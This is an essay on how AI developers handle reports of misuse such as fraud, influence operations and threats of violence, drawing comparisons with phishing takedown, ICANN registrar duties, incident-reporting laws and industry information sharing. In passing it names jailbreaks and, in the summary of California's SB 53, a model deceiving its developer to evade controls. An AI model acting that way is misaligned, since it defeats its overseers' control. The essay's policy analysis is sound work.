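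A developer could require app owners, as a condition of access to its model, to accept complaints, investigate them, and send it serious cases within a fixed time, along with the time of the request and the user's identifier. Without the identifier, the developer might have to choose between ignoring the complaint and cutting off the whole app.

But this can't be the only route. The studio behind the dating-app fraud would have had no reason to forward complaints about itself. Its users had no reason to contact Anthropic either, because the apps presented everyone on them as human. If apps had to name their model supplier in their terms or app-store listing, a suspicious user or investigator would know where to write. A dishonest studio might lie about its supplier, but app stores could check.

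### Reports about a model and reports about a person

Most work on reporting in AI concerns flaws in the models. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre and colleagues argue that AI developers handle outsiders' reports of flaws much less well than software companies handle reports of security holes. They propose that researchers use a standard form that describes the flaw, the system and version affected, and how to reproduce the problem. They also propose that developers run disclosure programmes that cover a broad range of flaws and give legal protection to people who test models in good faith. Since the same flaw often affects several companies' models, they recommend a shared way to send a report to all of them.

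The standard form would also help with reports of misuse, since Vasek and Moore's minimal notices were less effective than their detailed ones. But a report that someone is misusing a model needs different evidence and a different response from a report of a flaw in the model.

Suppose a researcher discovers that a certain wording makes a model write threatening messages. The developer can try the same wording, confirm the result and change the safeguards without knowing who else has used it. Now suppose a man uses the model to write threatening messages to his former partner. To confirm this, the developer has to find his account and read his requests, because experimenting with the model won't show what he did. Those requests may look harmless, since anybody could ask for "a firm message about collecting my things".

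The two kinds of report also differ in how much speed and secrecy they need. A researcher may agree to keep a flaw quiet until the developer fixes it, and then publish. The former partner needs help quickly, and her name should never reach the man she reported. If both reports arrive in the same inbox, a team trained to reproduce flaws may close her case because there is nothing to reproduce. If the man used a jailbreak, the developer should both deal with his account and fix the weakness.

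### A report on an invented scam

Ruth, who is 61, meets "Daniel" on a messaging service. He says he is an engineer on an oil rig, and over five weeks he persuades her to put £6,200 into a fake trading site. One of his messages begins, "Here is a warmer version of your reply." Ruth tells her bank, which suspects that he pasted text from an AI model. With her permission, the bank sends a report to several AI developers.

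| Field | What the bank writes | How the developer uses it |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | "Daniel" persuaded a customer to pay £6,200 into a fake trading site | Sends it to the fraud team |
| Is it still going on? | Yes, he wrote this morning | Decides how urgent it is |
| Exact words | Three long messages, copied and not retyped | Searches its records for the same text |
| Times | Date, time and time zone of each message | Narrows the search |
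| Where | The messaging account, phone number and address of the trading site | Looks for the same details in other conversations |
| Why AI? | The stray sentence about a "warmer version" | Judges whether a search is worthwhile |
| Model or app | Unknown | Knows that the report may belong to another company |
| Evidence | Screenshots and the payment record | Checks that the story is consistent |
| Sender | A named contact in the bank's fraud team | Asks questions and considers the bank's past reports |
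| Who may be told | Not "Daniel", and not any app he used | Avoids warning him or exposing Ruth |

The exact words matter most because, like the web address in a phishing report, they let the recipient locate the abuse. "Good morning, my dear" would match thousands of innocent conversations, but a long sentence about a broken crane and a daughter's school fees will probably match only one. If the developer finds that conversation, staff can look at the rest of the account, where they may see the same story sent under a dozen names. If the request came through an app, the user identifier shows which of the app's customers to investigate.

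If the developer finds no match, the report may still be true. "Daniel" may have edited or translated the text, or used another company's model or an open-weight one. The developer may also have deleted the conversation or never stored it. The bank should therefore send the report early, before the records expire.

A match shows that the model produced the words, but it doesn't prove that anyone used them for fraud. A dishonest competitor could report a company's ordinary sales email, written with an AI model, as part of a scam. A match should therefore lead to a review of the account, not straight to a ban.

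The developer also has to be careful about what it reveals when it answers a report. If it told everyone whether a piece of text came from its model, a controlling husband could paste in his wife's message to find out whether she had asked an AI for advice. The developer could acknowledge every report and ask for any missing details, but tell only organisations it has vetted, such as Ruth's bank, whether it found the account.

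## Who has a reason to act and who is obliged to

Ruth's bank has a reason to write a careful report, because it may have to refund her and wants to keep its customers. Many victims have no organization with a similar reason to help them. In *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down*, Moore and Clayton (2008) compared how long different kinds of criminal website stayed up and concluded that the motivation of whoever asks for removal matters more than the legal penalties or the criminals' technical tricks.

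| Content, 2007–08 | Who sought removal | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing on free web space | The impersonated company | 4.3 hours | 0 hours |
| Phishing on hacked machines | The impersonated company | 3.5 hours | 0 hours |
| Rock-phish gang's domains | Several banks at once | 70 hours | 33 hours |
| Fast-flux phishing | Usually one bank | 96 hours | 25.5 hours |
| Fake escrow agents | Volunteers | 222 hours | 24.5 hours |
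| Recruitment of money mules | Volunteers, as a low priority | 308 hours | 188 hours |
| Child sexual abuse images | Hotlines and police | 719 hours | 288 hours |
| Fast-flux pharmacies | Apparently nobody | 1,371 hours | 1,405 hours |

(A median of zero means that most sites had gone before the researchers could visit them.)

A fake escrow agent pretends to hold a buyer's money until the goods arrive. It invents a company instead of imitating one, so no company has a brand to defend. Mule-recruitment sites hurt banks, because mules launder the money that phishing brings in, but each bank bears only a small share of the harm. Suppose it costs £300 to remove such a site and removal saves each of twenty banks £100. Together the banks would gain £1,700, but a bank that paid for the removal alone would lose £200. In 2007 and 2008, no bank or takedown company pursued these sites.

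No law specifies what a phishing takedown request must contain or what happens to a host that ignores it. Child sexual abuse images are illegal almost everywhere, yet they stayed up for a month on average.

### Testing the explanation

The types of site differ in which hosts they use and how easy they are to recognise as criminal, as well as in who wants them removed. The two fastest rows cover only the phishing sites that the impersonated company knew about. Including the sites it missed raises the means to 48 and 49 hours, so child abuse images lasted about 15 times as long as ordinary phishing sites, rather than more than 150 times as long. Comparing only known sites is still defensible, since the hotline also knew about every site in its own data.

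Some comparisons within the study hold more circumstances constant. All the ordinary phishing sites imitated two brands belonging to one company. The 240 sites on free web space that the company knew about lasted 4.3 hours on average, while the 155 it had missed lasted 115 hours. The averages for sites on hacked machines were 3.5 and 104 hours. The brands and the kinds of host were the same, so the obvious explanation is that nobody had asked for the missed sites to come down. This shows that requests work, but it doesn't explain why some organisations make them and others don't.

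The pharmacies lasted 14 times as long as the fast-flux phishing sites, although both used the same evasive kind of hosting. Since the hosting was the same, the registrars' attitude might explain the gap. A registrar that sees a copy of a bank's login page knows it is fraudulent, but an online pharmacy could be legal somewhere.

The clearest comparison is between two sets of mule-recruitment sites with identical designs. One set imitated a real firm, Draper Investment, on seven domains, which all disappeared at about noon on October 9, 2007, after an average of 40 hours, apparently because the firm had complained. Eight days later the same design returned under the name of an invented firm, Cronos Investment, and those sites lasted 214 hours on average. Having a real victim didn't ensure quick removal, though. Other impersonated firms mostly just put a warning on their own websites, and the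 sites that imitated them lasted between 237 and 721 hours on average.

The child abuse images fit the theory less well, because the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), Britain's hotline, had a strong reason to want them removed. But as Clayton explained in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Slow removal of child sexual abuse image websites*, the IWF directly contacted only British hosts and passed everything else to police or a foreign hotline. About half of the sites were in the United States, where the hotline sent notices only to its own members. Banks and their contractors wrote to hosts everywhere, but the IWF told the researchers that it would be "treading on other people's toes" if it wrote to hosts abroad.

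The IWF later became more active abroad, which provides a rough test. BBC News' *Child abuse images removed faster* reports that the average removal time for images hosted overseas fell from 30 days in 2009 to 12 days in 2010, although the images were just as illegal in 2009. In its press release in Goldstein Report's *Global campaign rids web of child sexual abuse images*, the IWF attributed the drop to a joint project with foreign hotlines, companies and police. But people were also moving the images to legitimate picture-sharing services, which may respond faster than other hosts, so the project may not explain the whole drop. Today, according to IWF's *How we assess & remove content*, the hotline contacts overseas hosts itself if the images are still up after a grace period, and it alerts American hosts at the same time as the American hotline.

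Moore and Clayton go too far when they say that the legal framework has little effect, because their own account of defamation suggests otherwise. A British host can become liable for a defamatory page once somebody complains and usually removes it fairly promptly, whereas an American host has immunity and can leave the same page up for a long time. The person complaining has an equally strong reason to want the page removed in both countries. Moore and Clayton give no removal times for defamation, but the contrast suggests that law can change how a host responds to a request, while motivation determines whether anyone makes the request and keeps making it.

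### Why police are worse at takedown than companies

Police also want criminal websites taken down, and they have legal powers that banks lack. But *Taking Down Websites to Prevent Crime* (Hutchings, Clayton and Anderson, 2016) concluded that police were far less effective than commercial takedown firms. The study was based on interviews with 24 people from 18 organisations, including British police, takedown companies, impersonated organisations and hosts.

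Takedown companies have far more practice at removals than the police. Staff from five companies reported about a million removals over their careers, and six police interviewees reported 3,022. The organisations counted in different ways, and Hutchings and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, but differences in counting are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 300 to one.

Takedown companies learn with practice what each recipient wants. One host expects a support ticket, another an encrypted list of addresses, and a third a phone call in Mandarin. The companies adapt to each, employ people who speak the languages, and cultivate contacts in the hosts' abuse teams. British police, by contrast, usually sent everyone the same form.

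Police officers' legal authority could even slow them down. One officer said that registrars responded to about 80% of police requests by asking for a court order. Getting one takes time and money, and a host may accept only an order from its own country. Help from a foreign police force could take three months, since requests from abroad are rarely a priority for local officers. Some agencies threatened to prosecute hosts or have registrars' accreditation withdrawn, which made the companies more likely to insist on a court order the next time.

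Police may want a site to stay up while they collect evidence or identify the people behind it. If one force removes the site, it can ruin another force's investigation, which the interviewees called "blue-on-blue".

The study didn't measure how quickly police and companies got comparable sites removed. Its conclusion is based on the number of removals and on interviews with practitioners, some of whom sell takedown services. Still, the reasons they gave are specific, and police officers described several of them too. Hutchings and colleagues recommend that police either give the work to a specialist unit with enough cases to become good at it or pay a company to do it.

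In 2016, banks and other impersonated organisations still generally removed only sites that used their own brand, even when a mule-recruitment site might have been a better target. Some ignored phishing sites that seemed unlikely to do much damage and spent the money on blocking stolen passwords instead. Paid removal usually succeeds. The takedown company Axur (2025) reported removing 44,000 phishing sites that year, with a success rate of 98.79% and a median uptime of 9.76 hours.

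### Who plays the bank's part in AI misuse

An AI developer is itself the host, so it doesn't need to persuade one to act, but it does need a reason to spend money on finding abusers and closing their accounts. A bank that pursues a phishing site is trying to prevent its own losses. When a developer pursues someone who commits fraud with its model, it pays the investigators and gives up the fraudster's fees, while most of the benefit goes to strangers. In the case of the dating apps, Anthropic's customer was, at least indirectly, the studio that ran the apps rather than the people they deceived.

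In this respect a developer is more like a hosting company than a bank. The Dutch host whose records Bijmans and colleagues studied paid most attention to organisations that could hurt its business, and few victims of AI misuse have the power to hurt a developer's business.

Some misuse, though, also harms the developer. A customer whose API key has been stolen will dispute the bill, and resellers who open accounts in bulk may be exploiting discounts or free credit. If the theory is right, developers will act faster on this misuse than on misuse that harms only outsiders. Developers could check this by comparing the time from detection to action for the two groups. They would have to account for how hard each kind of abuse is to confirm, since a stolen key is easier to prove than a romance scam.

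Developers also have reasons to protect strangers. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish detailed accounts of misuse they have stopped, which suggests they see some value in being known for enforcement. A company that sells to banks and governments can lose contracts if its model becomes associated with crime. Many employees at these companies presumably also don't want to help criminals.

But misuse damages reputation only if somebody connects the harm to the model. A terrorist attack planned with a chatbot would be in the news for weeks. Ten thousand people who each lose a few hundred pounds to better-written scam messages may never learn that a model was involved, even though their total loss is large. Concern for reputation should therefore lead to more effort against rare, spectacular misuse than against common fraud.

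Liability has a similar weakness. Eight American state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. It says it has built strong protections for young people and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

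Suits like these give developers a strong financial reason to prevent the harms they describe. In most of these cases, the injured person or the attacker was talking to ChatGPT, so there is a conversation to show a court. The victim of a scammer who uses the model is in a much worse position, because the conversation belongs to the scammer. Liability may therefore lead developers to protect their own users first.

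The prospect of regulation could partly fill this gap, since legislators can care about harm spread too thinly for anyone to sue over. It works only if developers expect the rules to cover such harm.

### A contract duty on registrars

A rule can also oblige a company to act when it has little reason of its own to do so. On April 5, 2024, ICANN, which coordinates domain names, began enforcing a new duty in its contracts with registrars and with registries, the companies that run domain endings such as .top. A registrar that has "actionable evidence" of phishing or certain other abuse must promptly take whatever action is reasonably necessary to stop or disrupt it. This duty has no fixed deadline in hours. A separate clause requires registrars to review well-founded reports of illegal activity within 24 hours, but they don't have to suspend the domain after the review. The rules don't apply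 to country endings such as .nl.

Registrars had to approve the change, and 94% of the votes were in favour, according to *DNS Abuse Mitigation*, a 2026 briefing for GAC, the committee that represents governments at ICANN. Careful registrars had little to lose, because they were already paying for abuse teams that their cheaper competitors could operate without.

In the first results, the share of abuse reports that led to action rose from 84% to 94% by the end of 2024, according to SIDN's *ICANN's anti-abuse measures look to be having the desired effect* (2025). But the DNS Research Federation, which tracked phishing and malware domains from September 2024 to May 2025, found much lower rates.

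| Domain suspended or deleted within | September 2024 | By May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours of a report | 13% | 20% |
| 7 days of a report | 20% | about 55% |

The federation counted only what registrars and registries did to the domain name itself, so a case counted as a failure if a host deleted the phishing page but the name kept working. The federation also counted a domain again for each day someone reported it. Suppose a registrar suspends nine of ten domains on the day they are first reported, while the tenth is reported every day for eleven days and suspended on the last. The registrar has acted within 24 hours of the first report on 90% of the domains, but within 24 hours of only 10 of the 20 reports, or 50%. The NetBeacon Institute, which allows 30 days and counts each domain once in that time, gets rates of 80% to 90%.

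The trend in the federation's figures is more informative than the levels, because the method stayed the same. The rise in the seven-day rate is large, but the measurements began five months after the duty took effect, so there is no earlier baseline. There is also no comparison group of similar registrars without the duty. The improvement could partly reflect better reports or pressure from elsewhere. By the federation's count, registries, not registrars, made 64% of the suspensions that came within a day.

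Direct enforcement has reached only a small share of the problem. ICANN opened nearly 530 investigations in the first two years, and these contributed to action against more than 25,000 domains, according to NiceNIC's *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026). That is equal to about 2% of the number of phishing domains the Cybercrime Information Center counted in three months of 2026. Most of any effect must come from registrars that changed their habits to avoid an investigation. ICANN's board has said that its compliance figures can't show the overall impact because they cover only the cases that reach ICANN.

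The duty also has not reduced the number of domains that criminals register for phishing. eco's *How is DNS abuse actually measured* (2025) reports that this number rose by 8% or 35% between 2024 and 2025, depending on the source. Faster suspension could contribute to the increase if criminals buy more domains to replace those they lose. An ICANN working group is now considering whether a registrar that confirms abuse on one domain should also have to check the customer's other domains. The group aims to publish its first report by February 2027.

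### What the AI laws require

The main AI incident laws in Europe and the United States require developers to report certain events to a government, but reporting an event doesn't oblige a developer to close anyone's account.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) sets out the legal definitions. The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73, which contains the reporting deadlines, applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as some used in hiring or medicine. A general chatbot doesn't normally fall into that class.

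Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate obligations, and they can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the code's deadlines alongside the American and Chinese rules. Under the code, reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason not to report one.

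California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's files, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- developers lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

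California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act originally set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but the final version adopts California's definition.

| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
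| EU code of practice | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, other periods for other harms |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
| China, Interim Measures | Illegal content, and users' illegal activity | No fixed number of days |

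Most of the misuse described so far would fall outside the American laws. The dating-app fraud injured nobody physically and is very unlikely to have cost its victims a billion dollars. The same goes for the propaganda in Bangui and the theft of login tokens from 40 organisations. The European definition is broader, because serious harm to property could include a large theft, but it generally excludes near misses, such as when a classifier blocks a request for help with a dangerous virus.

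There are good reasons for these laws to set a high threshold for reporting. Anthropic alone bans millions of accounts a year, and a government office that received a report on each would learn very little from them. But the high threshold also means the laws do almost nothing to strengthen the weak incentive to deal with ordinary fraud.

China's rules are the exception. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, are better known for requiring developers of many public-facing models to register them and pass a security assessment before release, but Article 14 also covers everyday misuse. A provider that discovers a user doing something illegal must respond, for example with a warning, restricted functions or a ban, and must keep records and report to the authorities. Article 15 requires a complaints channel with published response times. Zhang and colleagues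 explain that emergency guidelines from September 2025 add four levels of severity and recommend automatic monitoring of what users type and what models answer.

This comes closer to ICANN's duty, since it requires action against the abuser. It also shows the danger of copying such a duty without its limits. ICANN's contract lists a few technical kinds of abuse, but "illegal activity" in China includes political speech that other countries protect, so the clause can oblige a provider to report dissidents as well as stop fraudsters.

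Duties that begin when a company learns of abuse can also discourage it from looking. Moore and Clayton describe how a British parliamentary committee faced this problem in 2007. The committee wanted internet providers to become liable for harmful traffic from a customer's infected computer soon after being told about it. It also wanted providers to monitor their networks more actively, but struggled to reconcile the two aims because a provider that monitored more would find more to be liable for. The government rejected the proposal. An AI developer that must report the abuse it discovers has the same reason not to look, unless the law also requires it to.

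### When to tell the police

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, most of them at a secondary school, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account about eight months earlier.

The Wall Street Journal reported later that month that OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence. Employees debated whether to alert the Canadian police. The company's rule was to refer a user to the police if there was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, and it decided that the conversations didn't meet that threshold. It closed the account but contacted the police only after the attack.

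Within weeks, OpenAI told the Canadian government it had loosened the rule. A user no longer had to reveal a target, a method and a time before the company would consider a referral. OpenAI said it would have reported the account under the new criteria and promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police.

The ban worked as enforcement against misuse of the model, but it had little bearing on the attack, which didn't depend on ChatGPT. Only somebody outside the company could have intervened, so the decision that mattered was whether to refer the case to police. Nobody knows whether a referral would have saved anyone. Police had already dealt with the attacker over mental health concerns, so a report might have added to what they knew, or it might have been just one more warning among many.

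None of the American incident laws would clearly have required a report. Eight deaths are far below California's threshold of 50, and the 24-hour deadline applies only to an event that already counts as a critical safety incident. OpenAI was following its own rule, which it changed under public and political pressure. The episode supports the view that concern for its reputation can make a developer act quickly, but OpenAI changed the rule only after people had died.

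A looser rule also has drawbacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer flags 100,000 accounts a year for violent content, and that ten of the users will attack someone. If it refers every account to the police, they receive 10,000 reports for each attacker. A stricter rule might refer 1,000 accounts that include four of the ten. Police would have 250 reports per attacker, but no reports on the other six. The people reported wrongly include novelists, frightened teenagers and people who said something vile while angry, and some of them will have officers at their door.

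The developer bears little of that burden. After Tumbler Ridge, it has more to fear from missing one important report than from making thousands of needless ones. Police have to sort through all the reports, and the interviews by Hutchings and colleagues suggest that officers with the right skills were already scarce. A direct contact between the developer and the police should help, for the same reason that takedown companies cultivate contacts at hosts. Developers could also publish how many users they refer and, if police are willing to tell them, how many of those referrals proved useful.

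### Do fixed deadlines speed up removal?

The Take It Down Act, an American law signed in May 2025, requires platforms to remove a nonconsensual intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The law covers images made with AI as well as real photographs. Platforms had until May 19, 2026, to set up a process for handling requests, and the Federal Trade Commission can penalise those that don't comply.

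The rule is too new to have much of a record. The best indirect evidence comes from the 2024 experiment on X, in which the platform acted quickly on copyright complaints about intimate images but not on reports that the images were nonconsensual. American copyright law protects a platform from liability only if it removes material promptly after a valid notice. At the time, no comparable federal rule covered nonconsensual images. The difference suggests that a legal consequence can make removal much faster, even if the law sets no deadline in hours.

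A deadline helps most in the slowest cases. If every host had obeyed a 48-hour limit in 2007, the median lifetime of phishing sites would not have changed, but their total live hours would have fallen by more than half. A deadline could help similarly with the reports in the ICANN figures, about 45% of which were still unresolved after a week.

For images that spread quickly, 48 hours is a long time. A deadline may also lead a platform that used to respond in six hours to decide that 40 is good enough. And a deadline that starts with a request doesn't cover images the victim hasn't found.

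Pressure to act quickly also encourages companies to remove material without checking it. Moore and Clayton describe a 2004 experiment in which Dutch researchers posted text from an 1871 tract, long out of copyright, with ten internet providers and then sent false copyright complaints. Seven removed it, taking between three hours and three days. In a similar test, a British provider took down a passage by John Stuart Mill, while an American one first asked for a declaration under penalty of perjury. The researchers weren't willing to make a false declaration, so the passage stayed up.

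## What is lost when defenders do not share what they know

Even a company with every reason to remove a phishing site can't act until it knows the site exists. In 2008, Moore and Clayton found that the takedown company a bank had hired often didn't know about sites that competing takedown companies had already found.

Researchers were trying to explain why they kept measuring average phishing site lifetimes of several days when takedown companies said they removed sites within hours. According to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, the researchers received lists of phishing addresses, called feeds, from several sources, including two takedown companies that did not share their feeds with each other. If one company found a site that imitated the other's client, it did nothing, and the company with the contract never heard about it.

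### How the researchers measured the loss

Using six months of feeds, Moore and Clayton sorted each bank's phishing sites by who had known about them and compared how long the sites lasted. *Co-operating to tackle "phishing"* (Clayton and Moore, 2008) gives the results for one bank that had hired a takedown company, referred to as A.

| Who knew about the site | Sites | Mean lifetime | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
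| Only company A | 361 | 21 hours | 0 hours |
| Company A first, others later | 84 | 92 hours | 7 hours |
| Others first, company A later | 744 | 69 hours | 22 hours |
| Only others | 1,215 | 254 hours | 40 hours |

Company A never learned about half of the sites that imitated its client. The researchers weren't sure why those sites came down, but their best guess was that other people had complained directly to the internet providers. Over the whole study, phishing sites lasted about five days longer when the responsible company never learned of them, and about two days longer when it learned of them late.

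The two-day figure is the weaker of these. The longer a site stays up, the more chances a second company has to find it, so late discovery will be correlated with a long lifetime even if it doesn't cause one. This may be why the 84 sites that company A found first also lasted so long. The same bias should make the five-day figure too small, because a long-lived site is harder to miss completely. But the missed sites could have differed in other ways, such as being on hosts that were slower to remove them.

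Clayton and Moore also estimated what sharing would have saved. Sites imitating company A's clients were online for a total of 1,005,000 hours in six months, and they calculated that sharing would have cut this to 418,000. For company B, the total would have fallen from 78,000 hours to 61,000. Using their earlier model of victims and losses, they valued these reductions at $163 million for A's clients and $3.5 million for B's. Over a full year, the combined savings would be $333 million, close to the $326 million they gave when they presented the finished paper.

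The estimate of extra hours is more reliable than the dollar estimate, because the model's victim counts were rough and the extra hours came late in a site's life, when fewer people are likely to visit. Threatpost quotes the researchers as more confident in the dollar estimate after they found that criminals kept advertising old sites. That advertising was much less common for ordinary phishing sites, the kind in the table, than for fast-flux ones, but the estimate also covers only two of several takedown companies.

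About 98% of the estimated loss fell on company A's clients. Company B may have had a better feed, or one that overlapped more with the researchers' other sources. A's clients were also bigger banks, and the share of sites a company missed rose with bank size.

### Why the companies refused

These figures help explain why the companies didn't share. If B had handed over its feed, nearly all the benefit would have gone to its competitor's customers.

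Takedown companies told the researchers that they understood sharing would speed up removal, but they wanted compensation. Eric Olson, a vice president at the takedown company Cyveillance, argued that finding phishing sites takes heavy investment, and that companies forced to give the results to weaker competitors would leave the business. Banks would then have only the least competent companies to choose from. Some takedown companies also weren't free to share because, as a PhishLabs employee explained, they often got spam data from internet providers under contracts that forbade passing it on.

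Moore and Clayton pointed out that anti-virus companies, which also compete, had exchanged malware samples since the early 1990s. Light Blue Touchpaper's *How can we co-operate to tackle phishing?* sets out their proposal for paying companies that share. Takedown companies would form a members-only club and send their feeds to a trusted third party, which would record who submitted each address and when. Every member would see the combined feed immediately. An auditor would later work out who had helped whom, and members that received more than they gave would pay a finder's fee.

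In their example, 500 phishing sites imitate the client of company A, which finds 400 of them, while company B finds the other 100. Another 500 sites imitate B's client, of which B finds 300 and A finds the other 200. Without sharing, the company responsible for removing each site misses 300 of the 1,000. With sharing, each company can pursue every site that imitates its client, and B owes A a fee for 100 sites, the difference between the 200 it received and the 100 it gave.

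A company might try to avoid the fee by copying an address from the combined feed and claiming to have found it independently. The organisers could catch this by adding a few invented addresses that appear nowhere else. Readers of the proposal suggested other ways to cheat, such as submitting every link in any email or setting up fake phishing sites to "discover". An auditor could penalise members with unusually high error rates, but Moore accepted that the club would need some basic trust.

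Another suggestion was to share the feeds after a delay, as some financial news services do with market prices. Moore objected that phishing data is valuable only when fresh. That seems too strict. Half of the sites that company A never learned about lasted more than 40 hours, so a list a day late would still have been useful for most of them.

### The APWG exchange

Moore suggested that APWG could run the club. APWG already collected reports from the public and passed them to banks and takedown companies. It now also runs an exchange called eCX. Lee and colleagues say that eCX gathers phishing addresses from security companies, financial institutions and internet providers and supplies them in real time. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains* (2022) notes that the exchange passes its data on to several other anti-phishing organisations.

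Lee and colleagues think Google's blocklist may have missed most of the addresses on APWG's exchange because Google wasn't a member, but they didn't test this. In the PhishTime experiments, Google listed nearly all the sites that researchers had reported only to APWG, so Google was getting some of APWG's information in 2019. Google may have stopped getting it since then, or it may get the reports sent to APWG but not the addresses that members exchange.

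### One operation, several AI models

In phishing takedown, the company that knew about a site often wasn't the one hired to remove it. An AI developer can close any abusive account on its own service, but if the people behind an account use several companies' models, each developer sees only part of what they are doing.

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that a Russian influence operation had used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed to be for another company's video model. It also reported that a group of Chinese-language users had written phishing emails and debugged malware with ChatGPT, then asked it how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek. OpenAI couldn't tell whether they went ahead. Ben Nimmo, who leads such investigations at OpenAI, told reporters that investigators get "just a glimpse" of how these people use a particular model, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are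 using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025).

In 2024, OpenAI shut down an influence operation it called A2Z. When Anthropic published a report in 2025 on an operation that had used Claude, OpenAI recognised the same people behind it. Both companies had investigated them, but OpenAI credits Anthropic's public report for the connection. It isn't clear whether the operators moved to Claude after OpenAI banned them or had been using both companies' models all along. If they moved, a private warning from OpenAI in 2024 might have let Anthropic stop them sooner.

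Warning other developers doesn't always help. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that the user also described running open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on local machines, where no developer can close an account. Social media companies were better placed to act, and according to the user, they removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

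Those companies can also pass information to developers. After a lead from Meta, OpenAI began investigating another operation, which placed pro-Russian articles on African news sites. Meta banned the operation's Facebook pages, and OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account used to write content for them. The user had also asked ChatGPT for image prompts to use with Google's Gemini.

### A lead from WhatsApp

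OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 31, 2026) describes a fraud network that probably operated in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city known for its scam compounds. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp.

The network ran several kinds of fraud at once. Some users posed as romantic partners and gradually introduced fake investments, while others offered invented gambling bonuses or pretended to be police officers collecting fines. They used ChatGPT to write and translate messages and to make images of forged passports, legal notices and trading screens. The scammers' messages suggest they were in contact with hundreds of people, some of whom lost thousands of dollars, though OpenAI couldn't confirm this. Other conversations mentioned workers' debts, fines and attempts to escape, which suggests that some of the people sending the messages had been trafficked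 themselves.

OpenAI banned the accounts and gave further details to other companies and the authorities. OpenAI doesn't say what WhatsApp's lead contained or how long the network had been using ChatGPT before the lead arrived. The case shows that a messaging company can alert a developer to abuse, but we can't tell how much time the lead saved.

WhatsApp and OpenAI would have seen different parts of the fraud. A messaging service can notice accounts that contact many strangers and are reported by them, but it may not know how the scammers wrote their messages. OpenAI could see the drafts, the forged documents and the staff records. But a request to translate an affectionate message looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know that the sender's phone number has drawn fifty complaints.

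### What AI developers share now

Developers' published case studies are the most visible form of sharing. Anyone can use them, including companies with no sharing agreement, but so can the abusers, and a case study may appear months after the abusers were banned. Developers also privately share indicators, which are details others can search for, such as an email address or the domain name of a fake website. OpenAI often reports giving indicators to "industry partners" but rarely names the partners or says what they did with the information.

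The most formal arrangement is run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says that all its members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. It covers three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks;
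- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, and the people behind them;
- capabilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping someone build a biological weapon.

The agreement focuses on national security and public safety, especially chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced hacking, and does not list ordinary fraud. A scammer who pays for an account and asks for translations hasn't gained unauthorised access to anything, so the Poipet network would probably fall outside the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum chose this narrow scope deliberately. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* argues that companies are more likely to keep taking part if they receive only information their specialists can use. Recipients may use the information only for safety and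 security, for example to improve their monitoring or build profiles of attackers.

There is little public evidence of how much the members share. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that they had exchanged all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks, and that this had helped them improve their safeguards, but it gave no number of warnings, bans or cases. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, had said that the details of how the agreement was used were unclear. It also found no public evidence that xAI, which isn't a member, regularly shared such information with other companies. The Forum plans to try sharing with developers outside its membership.

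One known use of the Forum protects the companies' own business. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three developers share information through it to detect distillation, in which a competitor collects a model's answers and trains its own model on them. This fits the pattern in phishing, where companies worked hardest on abuse that hurt them directly. It also suggests that rivals can cooperate to identify abusive customers when they want to.

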